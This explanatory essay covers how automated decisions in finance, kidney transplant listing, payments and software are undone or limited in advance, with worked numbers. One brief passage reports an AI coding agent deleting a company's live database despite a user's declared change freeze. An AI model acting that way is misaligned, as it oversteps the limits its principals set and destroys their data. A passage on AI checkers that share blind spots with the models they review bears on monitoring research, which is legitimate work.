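The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects transfers through the main payment and securities systems from being reversed when a firm goes bankrupt. Before then, the law in some European countries could cancel everything a bankrupt firm had done since midnight. A bank that received money from the firm in the morning and paid it on might have had to return it that afternoon, and could have failed too. Finality stops one reversal from setting off others, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct.

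The law sometimes requires the recipient of a mistaken payment to return it. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent nearly $900 million. Some lenders returned the excess, while others kept about $500 million. A federal judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. Citibank's staff made the mistake while using confusing software, so it was not an automated decision, but the bank would have faced the same two-year lawsuit if a program had sent the payment.

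Settlement also limits the cancellation of share trades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokers. Its *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets out when FINRA officers can cancel trades made outside the exchanges. They should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of a bad trade, and no later than the start of trading the next day. If badly wrong information about a share issue distorts trading for several days, they can cancel all the resulting trades together, except those that have reached their settlement date.

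American shares settled three business days after the trade until 2017, and have settled after one since May 2024. Suppose people trade on wrong information from Monday to Wednesday, and nobody notices the mistake until Wednesday evening. Under the three-day timetable, officials could still have cancelled all three days' trades before they settled, but now they could cancel only Wednesday's. Faster settlement reduces the risk that a trading partner goes bankrupt before delivering, but it leaves less time to cancel trades made in error.

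### The cancelled trades of 6 May 2010

During the brief market collapse of 6 May 2010, some shares traded for a penny. Dealers required to quote a price at all times had posted placeholder bids they never expected anyone to accept. When genuine buyers withdrew, sellers' programs accepted the placeholders. Bids for the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) that the exchanges agreed on which trades to cancel as the market closed that afternoon. They chose trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from the share's last price at or before 2:40. In total, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. More than two-thirds of these securities were exchange-traded funds,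 which hold a collection of investments and whose own shares trade on an exchange.

The 60 per cent threshold for cancelling trades produced very different results for people in nearly the same position. If a share was trading at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it for $16 got it back, but one who sold it for $16.10 did not, and had lost almost $24 once the price recovered. In exchange-traded funds alone, about 21,700 trades took place at 10 to 60 per cent below the 2:40 price. None of these were cancelled, although they outnumbered the trades cancelled in the whole market. No trades in Procter & Gamble were cancelled either, as its shares fell by about 37 per cent at their worst.

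Under their ordinary rules, the exchanges could cancel a trade if its price was 3 to 10 per cent away from the reference price, depending on the share's price and how many other shares were affected. But the rules also let them set a higher threshold, and traders did not know which threshold would apply. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) criticised the process as unclear and said that reports linked it to further confusion that day.

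There is a good case for a high threshold for cancelling trades. Someone who buys Accenture for a penny should know that something has gone wrong, but someone who buys a share at 20 per cent off in a falling market may reasonably think it is a bargain, and their purchase helps to stop the fall. A low threshold helps more sellers, but it also takes shares away from more people who bought in good faith.

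In September 2010, the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades in many situations. If a disturbance affected 20 or more securities and no single-share trading pause applied, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 per cent away from the reference price. For 5 to 19 securities, the threshold was 10 per cent. With the 2:40 price as the reference, the 30 per cent threshold would have covered about 4,300 of the fund trades that the exchanges let stand in May.

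Fixed thresholds helped traders predict which trades would be cancelled, but they could also invite manipulation. The fund industry's association worried that someone could deliberately cause a bad trade in one more share and so raise the threshold for the whole disturbance from 10 to 30 per cent. The SEC promised to pursue anyone who did this. The fixed rule could also prevent firms from undoing their own mistakes. Knight Capital had to keep nearly all its unwanted trades in 2012 because few of the prices had moved by 30 per cent.

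### How a cancellation harms someone else

Suppose a company's shares are worth $60 each, and in a sudden crash Ana's broker sells 1,000 of them for her at $20. The buyer is Ben, a dealer who does not want to gamble on the price, so he hedges with an opposite trade, selling 1,000 shares to Carla at $30. The price then returns to $60.

With a 60 per cent line, the exchange cancels trades at $24 or less. It cancels Ana's sale to Ben but not Ben's sale to Carla. Ben still owes Carla 1,000 shares and has to buy them at $60. The table shows each person's gain or loss compared with trading at $60 throughout.

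| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trades stand | −$40,000 | +$10,000 | +$30,000 |
| The exchange cancels Ana's sale only | $0 | −$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| The exchange cancels both sales | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ana's sale stands, but at $24 | −$36,000 | +$6,000 | +$30,000 |

Ben made no mistake and took very little risk, but he pays for Ana's rescue while Carla keeps her bargain. Cancelling both sales seems fairer, but Carla has already sold her shares to somebody else. The exchange would have to follow the chain of sales to its end, and part of it may run through other markets. On 7 May 2010, several options exchanges decided to cancel some of the previous day's trades in options, contracts that traders often use to hedge shares. A dealer who had hedged shares with options could therefore have lost the options overnight while still holding the shares.

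Dealers understood this danger during the crash. *Written Statement of Leonard J. Amoruso* (Amoruso, 2010) describes a dealer who buys 50,000 Procter & Gamble shares at 20 per cent below their earlier price and sells them the same day. If an exchange then cancels the purchase, the dealer owes 50,000 shares in a rising market. Amoruso, who was Knight's general counsel, thought that some dealers may have stayed out of the market for this reason, which would have deepened the fall. The exchanges cancelled no Procter & Gamble trades, but no dealer could know that at 2:47, because the exchanges did not choose the cutoff for cancellations until the close. The incentive Amoruso described is real, although he offered no figures and Knight was itself a dealer with an interest in the rules.

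Knight and three other firms wanted the exchanges to let bad trades stand and change the price instead. Ben would then keep the shares he needed for Carla and would not have to rush to replace them at the current market price. His profit or loss would depend on the adjusted price. At $24 he would still make a profit, but at $60 he would lose $30,000, the same as under a cancellation. An adjustment removes Ben's uncertainty, but someone still has to pay for the mistake.

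The exchanges eventually moved away from cancelling trades. In a proposal published in the Federal Register (2022), the exchange NYSE Arca argued that price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average, protect investors better because they prevent bad trades from happening. Trades inside the bands now stand, with a few exceptions, such as when the bands are set around the wrong price. If a company merges every ten of its $5 shares into one, each new share should be worth about $50. If trading opens at $5 by mistake, the bands would allow trades between $4.50 and $5.50 and block the correct price, so the exchange can still cancel those trades.

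### The race adjustment in kidney waiting lists

Exchanges can settle disputes with money, but a patient who is put on the kidney transplant waiting list too late loses time. For years, a formula delayed the listing of Black patients in the United States.

The formula estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratory software takes the level of creatinine, a waste product, from a blood test and combines it with the patient's age and sex. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means weaker kidneys. A widely used version from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Adults who are not yet on dialysis can start collecting waiting time for a transplant when the estimate is 20 or less. If the rest of the formula gave 18, a Black patient's estimate was 20.9, too high to start collecting waiting time.

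The adjusted estimate reached 20 only when the unadjusted one had fallen to about 17.3. For a patient whose unadjusted estimate fell by two points a year, this caused a delay of about 16 months. The formula did not make the whole decision, because hospital staff registered the patients, but a fixed rule used its result to determine when the clock started.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, banned race-adjusted formulas for estimating kidney function from 27 July 2022. The switch was fairly simple because laboratories only had to change their calculation. But it helped only people who had not yet started accruing waiting time. OPTN reported that 6,629 Black candidates joined the kidney list in the next six months, compared with 6,605 in the previous six, and that the number of transplants for Black candidates did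 not change much.

Repair began on 5 January 2023 with a second rule, which gave every kidney transplant centre until 3 January 2024 to tell its patients about the correction, check its whole waiting list, and apply to restore lost waiting time. The evidence had to come from old medical records. According to a sample letter to patients from The Alliance (2023), an organ donation organisation, the centre needs a laboratory report with the creatinine level and a race-adjusted estimate of kidney function above 20 that falls to 20 or less under a formula without race. Staff might find this in their own files, or have to ask the patient's earlier doctors, outside laboratories or dialysis centres.

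The network processed only 145 corrections in the first two months. After six months, it had corrected the waiting times of more than 6,100 candidates, according to *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* (2023), a report by UNOS, which ran the network. *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) gives the results at the deadline.

| Result of the correction | Number |
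|---|---|
| Corrections processed | 14,701 |
| Patients with at least one correction | 13,528 |
| Median waiting time restored | 1.7 years |
| Longest waiting time restored | 21 years |
| Applications not processed | 781 |

A quarter of the corrected registrations gained 2.9 years or more. Corrections averaged 64 per transplant centre across 230 centres. A computer could have recalculated that many estimates in less than a second, so finding, submitting and checking the evidence took up the year. Some of the 781 remaining applications lacked a date or a laboratory value, and others came from people who did not qualify.

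By April 2024, 2,709 of the corrected candidates had received a kidney from a deceased donor. The extra time probably brought many of these transplants forward, but some of the patients would have received a kidney by then anyway, and the figures do not show which patients belong to which group.

Extra waiting time could help only patients who were still waiting for a kidney, not those who had died or become too ill for surgery. A patient who had spent two unnecessary years on dialysis before a transplant could not get those years back, and a kidney already transplanted into someone else could not be reassigned. Howell counts only registered candidates, so the number of people who died or lost a chance of a transplant because of the formula remains unknown.

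When the correction moved 13,528 candidates up the queue, others who had never needed a correction moved down relative to them. Like Ben, they had done nothing wrong, but their case for compensation is weaker than his because their earlier places in the queue partly reflected the error. Leaving the list alone would have kept Black patients at a disadvantage because of that error.

The repair was still unfinished after the deadline. Centres had to review their patients, but the rules did not explicitly require them to tell each patient the result. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, proposed that centres should do so, and should also record how they confirm a patient's race and which records they search. Poff's briefing rejected a standard list of sources because centres differ in size and in the records they can reach. The new rules took effect on 10 September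 2025, more than three years after the ban on the old formula (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025).

### Why software can make repair easier

The old kidney formula's mistakes were easier to repair than mistakes in doctors' judgement would have been, because anyone with the original numbers could calculate the correct answer. If thousands of doctors had each underestimated Black patients' need for a transplant, nobody could have worked out how much waiting time each patient had lost.

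Rerunning a rule can also be much faster than reviewing cases by hand. Suppose a benefits office discovers a mistake that may have affected 300,000 claims. If a clerk needs half an hour for each file, the review takes 150,000 hours, or about 83 years of one person's work. If the office has kept the original data, a program can apply the corrected rule overnight and list the claims where the result changes. If there are 12,000 of these, clerks would need 6,000 hours to check them, and the office could start by paying people whose claims contain clear errors.

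A rerun can be fairer as well as faster because it includes people who never complain, such as the Cigna patients who did not appeal. The people who do complain are unlikely to be those who most need help. In the kidney correction, patients with complete medical records were more likely to regain their waiting time than patients whose old test results had been lost. A central record of the tests would have removed most of that difference.

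The market's response in May 2010 shows how well canceling trades can work. More than 7 million trades took place between 2:40 and 3 p.m., and each had a recorded price and time, so the exchanges could find every trade that met their test for cancellation. But they still had to decide where to set the cutoff, and the electronic exchange BATS told the SEC that the time it took to agree on the percentage had delayed the announcement of the cancellations.

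Rerunning a decision also can't correct a bad input. If a hospital recorded a Black patient's race wrongly, a search of the waiting list for Black patients would miss that patient every time. A program that sends out 300,000 corrections in a night is itself an automated decision system and can spread a mistake just as widely. Checking a random sample of corrections by hand before sending the rest takes little effort compared with repairing such a mistake.

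### What the log should contain

To rerun its decisions, an organisation needs to have recorded five things when the system made them.

| What to record | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Inputs, exactly as the system received them | Staff cannot calculate what the answer should have been |
| Version of the model or rule, with its settings | Staff cannot separate faulty decisions from sound ones |
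| Time of the decision and of the action | Staff cannot tell which cases fall within the period of the fault |
| Action the system carried out | Staff know what the program recommended, but not what it did |
| Recipient | Staff can count the mistakes but not correct them |

The log should keep a copy of the input values, or a link to a version of the record that nobody can overwrite, because databases change. If a patient's file shows only the latest creatinine level, reviewers can't use it to establish when an earlier level should have started the clock. If staff later correct an address or an income figure, a rerun would use information that was not available in the original run.

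Decisions are harder to reproduce when a system is built on a large language model, because the supplier may retire the model and even the same model can give different answers to the same question. An organisation that wants to repair such decisions should save the original answers so that it can compare them with the result of a corrected rule or with a person's judgement.

When a system refuses someone, it can be hard to record who that person was. Websites that turned away real visitors during Cloudflare's November outage might have logged their network addresses, but many people can share an address, and the websites would often have had no way to contact them. For payments and trades, it also helps to record where the money or shares went next, so that an exchange can take account of a buyer who has resold his shares before it cancels anything.

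A log of medical decisions contains sensitive information that criminals could steal, and people may reasonably object if an organisation keeps it forever. But deleting it early can make it impossible to correct past decisions. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for a period that suits each system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be long enough to investigate a bad trading day, but a typical patient in the kidney correction needed evidence from well over a year earlier.

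## Limits set before a system acts

A limit that applies before a system acts leaves less damage to repair, and it works even if nobody has noticed a fault. It can be a cap on the size of an order, a wait between stages of a software release, or a rule that prevents a program from taking certain actions. These limits also block or slow some useful actions, so people tend to relax them when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

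### Limits on orders

Some American brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. A broker that offered this "naked access" might not know what its customers were trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended the practice in 2011. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

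The rule requires a broker to check every order before it reaches the exchange. The broker must block an order that would exceed a credit or capital limit set in advance, or that looks like a mistake, for example because its price is far from the market price. The broker must control these checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

With a hard limit, the damage doesn't depend on how long people take to react. The program in the SEC's example places $6 million of orders a second, so a $30 million limit would stop it after five seconds, even if staff took two hours to notice the fault.

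The rule already applied to Knight Capital when its router failed in 2012. Knight checked orders at several points before they reached the router, but the router created the bad orders, and no program compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. The router's price limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that started the crisis. The SEC noted that some strategies in one Knight trading group shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The firm therefore knew how to build such a control but had not applied it to the router.

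A limit also has to be low enough to stop errors. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker typed the value of a basket of shares into the box for the number of units. The table shows how the firm's controls affected the order, using figures from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
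| Remaining after two hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | $189 billion |
| Remaining after automatic suspensions | about $26 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The order system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. The system also had hard blocks that nobody could override, one of which stopped any order worth more than $2 billion in a single stock. But the basket was spread across 349 stocks, so the average mistaken order was about $1.3 billion and could pass, although the trader had intended an average of about $166,000. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the size of whole baskets since 2013, and a similar limit in London would have stopped the whole basket.

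The trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. By then an index of European shares had fallen just over 4 per cent, and Citigroup eventually lost $48 million. A human made the original mistake, but the algorithm's speed determined how much of the basket reached the market. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which, together with the suspensions, kept sales below 1 per cent of the orders it received. Human monitoring was much less useful, and one team did not send an email about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

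Citigroup had raised one of its limits when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and did not properly review it afterwards. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of problems its inspectors have found, lists similar mistakes at other firms. Some set limits too high for their business, fail to reverse temporary increases, or exempt certain kinds of order. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order that triggered a warning, and that a supervisor check their reasons.

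These precautions take time, and a tight limit will sometimes block a genuine trade that a firm needs to protect itself in a falling market. A limit on one firm also does not cap the market's total. The fund company that sold $4.1 billion of futures on 6 May 2010 did so deliberately, so a limit designed to catch mistakes might have let the order through.

### Releasing a change in stages

Suppose a company has a million users and sends a software change to 1 per cent of them, then to 10 per cent, then to everyone, waiting a day between stages. If the change has a fault that shows after one hour, staff can stop the release when only 10,000 people have it. If the fault takes three months to show, all million users will have had the change for nearly three months by then.

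| Wait between stages | Time until everyone has the change | People exposed if the fault shows after one hour | People exposed if it shows after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Immediate | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 days | 200 days | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With one-day waits, the slow fault affects 10,000 people for a day, 100,000 for another day, and a million for the remaining 88 days. That is 88.1 million days of exposure, only about 2 per cent less than the 90 million from releasing the change to everyone at once. Waiting 100 days at each stage would work much better and leave ten days to react after the fault appeared. But if the change is good, 900,000 people would have to wait more than six months for it.

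Even that calculation is generous to staged rollout in medicine, because it assumes that the first group is large enough to reveal the fault. A bug that crashes every computer will be obvious among 10,000 users. Suppose instead that a change to a medical program injures one patient in 10,000 over 90 days. The first group would have one injury on average, and the chance of having none at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

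If an injury did occur, doctors would probably blame the patient's illness. The second group would have about ten injuries, which might still be too few to stand out. Staged rollout therefore works much better for software crashes than for clinical harm, which takes longer to appear and affects only a few of the people exposed.

A staged release can miss faults that appear only when nearly everyone has the change. *Driverless Finance* (Allen, 2020), a law review article, describes "correlation by algorithm", the danger that markets become unstable because a few algorithms make decisions for many investors. If 1 per cent of investors had the same trading agent, the agents could all sell at once without moving prices much. The early stages would therefore go well, and the problem would emerge after the full release.

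The early stages of a rollout must put the change to real use, which did not happen at Knight Capital. Staging security updates leaves some users exposed while they wait, a risk that CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have now accepted.

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

A company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally needs a new review by the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the device and how the company will test them. The company can then make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its X-ray-reading program on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the program's accuracy on a separate set of test images stays above a stated level.

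Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a company's plan for changing a device should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. The company should not release an update that fails its test. The plan should also explain how the company will deliver updates, inform users and monitor the device's performance in real use. The law allows the FDA to require companies to give notice if a device does not work as intended under the plan.

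In 2023, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles calling for ways to detect changes that fall short of the performance criteria, and to reverse or stop them. The principles are not binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan may need a new review.

These plans set the test before the company knows the result, so the company cannot lower the standard later to pass a disappointing update. But the test can detect only the errors it measures. An update might read X-rays as accurately as before while its new layout leads doctors to overlook a warning. Restoring the earlier version may take minutes, but somebody first has to notice the problem.

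### Holding suspicious payments

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, criminals trick people into sending them money. Most British bank transfers arrive almost immediately, and a fraudster can move the money on within minutes. British consumers lost £460 million to APP fraud in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned.

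Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects a scam has been able to hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that the bank must establish reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day, and that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. The bank can use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police, and must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied that the payment is legitimate. It must cover any interest and late fees the delay causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

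Because scams are rare, many holds will affect honest customers. Frontier Economics counted about 35,000 scam payments a month after October 2024, in a system that carries more than 400 million payments a month. If banks held the most suspicious payment in every thousand, they would hold more than 400,000 a month. Even if these included every scam, over nine in ten would be genuine. The PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* points out that slowing genuine payments is likely to have economic and social costs.

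A hold can also fail because the victim trusts the fraudster. Firms told the FCA that a customer whose bank refuses a payment may send it through another provider. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, says victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening. The deception may last for months, so a four-day hold is useful mainly if bank staff can persuade the customer to doubt the fraudster's story.

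It is not yet clear how well the holds work. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams was about 21 per cent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, but it did not evaluate the power to delay payments. Banks also had to start reimbursing most victims in October 2024, so the fall does not show what the holds contributed. When consulting on the guidance, the FCA (2024) suggested comparing the number of held payments that banks later completed with the number they identified as fraudulent. Those figures would show how many legitimate payments banks delay for each scam they stop.

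### Trading in batches

A stock exchange normally handles orders one at a time, so a trader who reacts to news a few microseconds before everyone else can take the best price. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matching them in an auction at a single price. Arriving first within an interval would bring no advantage.

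One study measured price gaps between the E-Mini future and the SPY fund, which follow the same index. During a gap, a trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the other for an almost certain profit. The gaps typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each stayed about the same. Traders had spent heavily on speed, mainly to take the same profits from one another.

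Suppose one trader is 100 microseconds faster than a rival. In a continuous market, the faster trader wins every race. If the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, the lead matters only when the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, or in

0.1 ms / 100 ms = 0.1 per cent of cases.

Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would weaken the incentive to trade ever faster, but they would not give people time to intervene, because a person needs longer than that to react to a sound. The exchanges would have held 27,000 auctions during the 45 minutes that Knight's router malfunctioned, and it could have sent bad orders to all of them.

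The wait would hardly matter to most investors. A bigger obstacle is that an exchange switching alone might lose business to continuous markets, and traders would find it harder to hedge between the two. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders every few seconds, moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

Allen suggests other ways to slow finance, such as having regulators approve financial algorithms before firms use them. She also suggests requiring a circuit breaker in some smart contracts, which are programs that carry out financial agreements automatically, and running these contracts on systems whose operators can undo mistaken transactions. Advance approval would give regulators time to examine an algorithm, but it would not slow the algorithm once approved. Allen acknowledges that conclusive proof of safety is probably not feasible, and that her article argues for caution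 without giving equal weight to the benefits.

### When waiting does harm

A delay that costs a trader nothing may kill a patient with sepsis. Christopher Seymour and colleagues (2017) found that at 149 hospitals in New York State, the odds of death were 4 per cent higher for each extra hour staff took to complete a set of first steps that included giving antibiotics.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients die with prompt treatment, so the odds of death are 1 to 9, and a hospital holds every treatment for six hours while a second doctor reviews it. The odds rise by a factor of 1.04⁶, or about 1.27, and the death rate becomes

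(1.27 / 9) / (1 + 1.27 / 9) ≈ 12.3 per cent.

That is 23 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. To be worthwhile, the review would have to prevent more deaths than that, which is very unlikely, since unnecessary antibiotics rarely kill anyone so quickly. The study was observational, so the delays may not have caused all the extra deaths. Doctors may take longer to treat patients whose illness is harder to recognise, and those patients may be more likely to die anyway. But even if the delays caused only a quarter of the extra deaths, the hold would still cause about six per 1,000 patients.

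### Action envelopes

People can decide in advance which urgent decisions a machine may make alone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls the permitted set an "action envelope". A named person defines what the system may do at full speed and within what bounds, and staff check a sample of its actions afterwards. An action belongs in the envelope only if the organisation can undo it quickly enough to tolerate a mistake.

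The table gives some of Ghanem's examples from cybersecurity.

| Action | Who decides | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rank security alerts | Software alone | Ranking changes nothing on the network |
| Block a source of suspicious traffic | Software, while a person can intervene | The block expires automatically |
| Disconnect a working server | Software, if automatic restoration exists and staff have tested it; otherwise a person | The server can be restored |
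| Test an attack on a live system | A person, for each target | The permission has a time limit |
| Change the envelope | Always a person | A named owner answers for the change |

Ghanem also considers how much harm an error could do, whether an independent check exists, whether the decision is too urgent for human review, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information it is based on. Reversibility matters most because it limits the harm from a mistake to what the organisation can bear.

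An expiry time is particularly useful when an error is discovered late. Suppose a security program wrongly blocks 300 customers and nobody notices for 30 days. If each block ends after an hour, the customers lose 300 hours of access. If each block lasts until somebody removes it, they lose 216,000 hours. The expiry time works only if the same faulty rule does not immediately block the customers again, so the preset limits should also restrict how often the program can renew a block.

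The limits have to be technical, because a system can act against an instruction. In 2025, a user declared a freeze on changes, but an AI coding agent still had the access it needed to delete the company's live database, and it did so. Staff recovered the data from a snapshot, and the supplier then separated development data from live data.

Ghanem thinks that checking a sample of actions within a good envelope would catch more errors than asking people to approve every action, because people stop paying attention when they get too many requests. This is plausible given how Cigna's doctors approved refusals in batches, but it is untested, and Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis.

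Ghanem's proposal has most difficulty with actions that are both urgent and irreversible, because it would not let the machine take them at all. That rule makes sense for deleting a database, but it would stop a Patriot battery from firing automatically at a ballistic missile when there was no time for approval. Ghanem writes about software and acknowledges that physical systems, where actions are often irreversible, need separate treatment.

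People can also easily misjudge which actions are reversible. Staff can reconnect a server in seconds, but a hospital may have diverted an ambulance while it was offline. An envelope also needs to cap the total number of actions, for the same reason that software that isolates laptops needs a cap.

### Several suppliers and a way to work by hand

An organisation can also limit the damage from a common fault by using more than one supplier. If a security product has a 1 per cent chance each year of disabling every computer that runs it, a hospital that relies on one supplier has the same chance of losing all its computers. If the hospital divides them equally between two suppliers with independent faults, it has about a 2 per cent chance each year of losing half of them, but only a 0.01 per cent chance of losing them all in the same year.

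If a hospital splits its computers evenly between two products, the average number of computers lost stays the same, but losing half of them does much less harm than losing them all. The hospital also has to pay for two contracts, train staff on both products and protect itself against flaws in each.

Two AI suppliers may provide much less protection than two names suggest, because their models often learn from similar data. Ghanem proposes measuring how far one model shares another's blind spots. Suppose 10 per cent of the programs that one model writes contain a flaw, and a checking model misses 20 per cent of flaws from other sources. If the models' errors were independent, 2 per cent of the programs would be flawed and still pass the check. But if the checker misses 60 per cent of the first model's own flaws, 6 per cent will. Ghanem's measure divides the actual rate by the expected one:

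ρ = 0.06 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 3.

A value of 1 means that the errors are independent, and a higher value means that the models tend to fail together.

Early evidence suggests that combining different programs reduces failures, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same program, using 23 models. Taking the majority answer of three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues (2026), combining five programs achieved less than half the improvement expected if their errors had been independent. Other researchers have found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so the most capable models may be the least useful for checking one another.

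A manual fallback protects against faults that all the suppliers share, but it is usually slower, so work piles up. Suppose a pharmacy normally fills 600 prescriptions a day but can fill only 150 by hand. After a three-day outage, 1,350 prescriptions are waiting. If the restored system can handle an extra 100 a day, the pharmacy needs almost two weeks to catch up. Staff should therefore decide in advance which prescriptions come first.

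Staff also need practice using the fallback, and the information it depends on has to be available outside the main system. A paper form is little use if the patient's allergies are recorded only in the system that has failed. Regular drills would keep staff in practice, but they take time away from patients.

Firms are likely to spend too little on these precautions because other people get much of the benefit. Suppose a separate backup system would cost a payments company $3 million a year and reduce expected annual losses by $2 million for the company and $5 million for its customers. The total benefit would be more than twice the cost, but the company would lose $1 million a year by paying for it. Choosing the most popular supplier can also be sensible for each firm, even though it increases the number of firms that a single bad update can disable.

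British banks provide some evidence that firms act differently when they have to pay for losses. Since October 2024, the bank that receives a scam payment has had to pay half of the victim's reimbursement. Receiving banks used to have less reason to look for fraudsters among their own customers, and many have since strengthened their checks. Frontier Economics estimated that the value of scams fell by £73 million a year, while banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration.

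The reimbursement rule applied to all banks at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group, and some fraud may have moved to payments outside the rule. But fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which suggests the rule was at least partly responsible. A similar rule could make companies like Change Healthcare pay some of their customers' costs from an outage. If the payments were too large, though, they could drive smaller suppliers out of business and leave everyone more dependent on those that remained.
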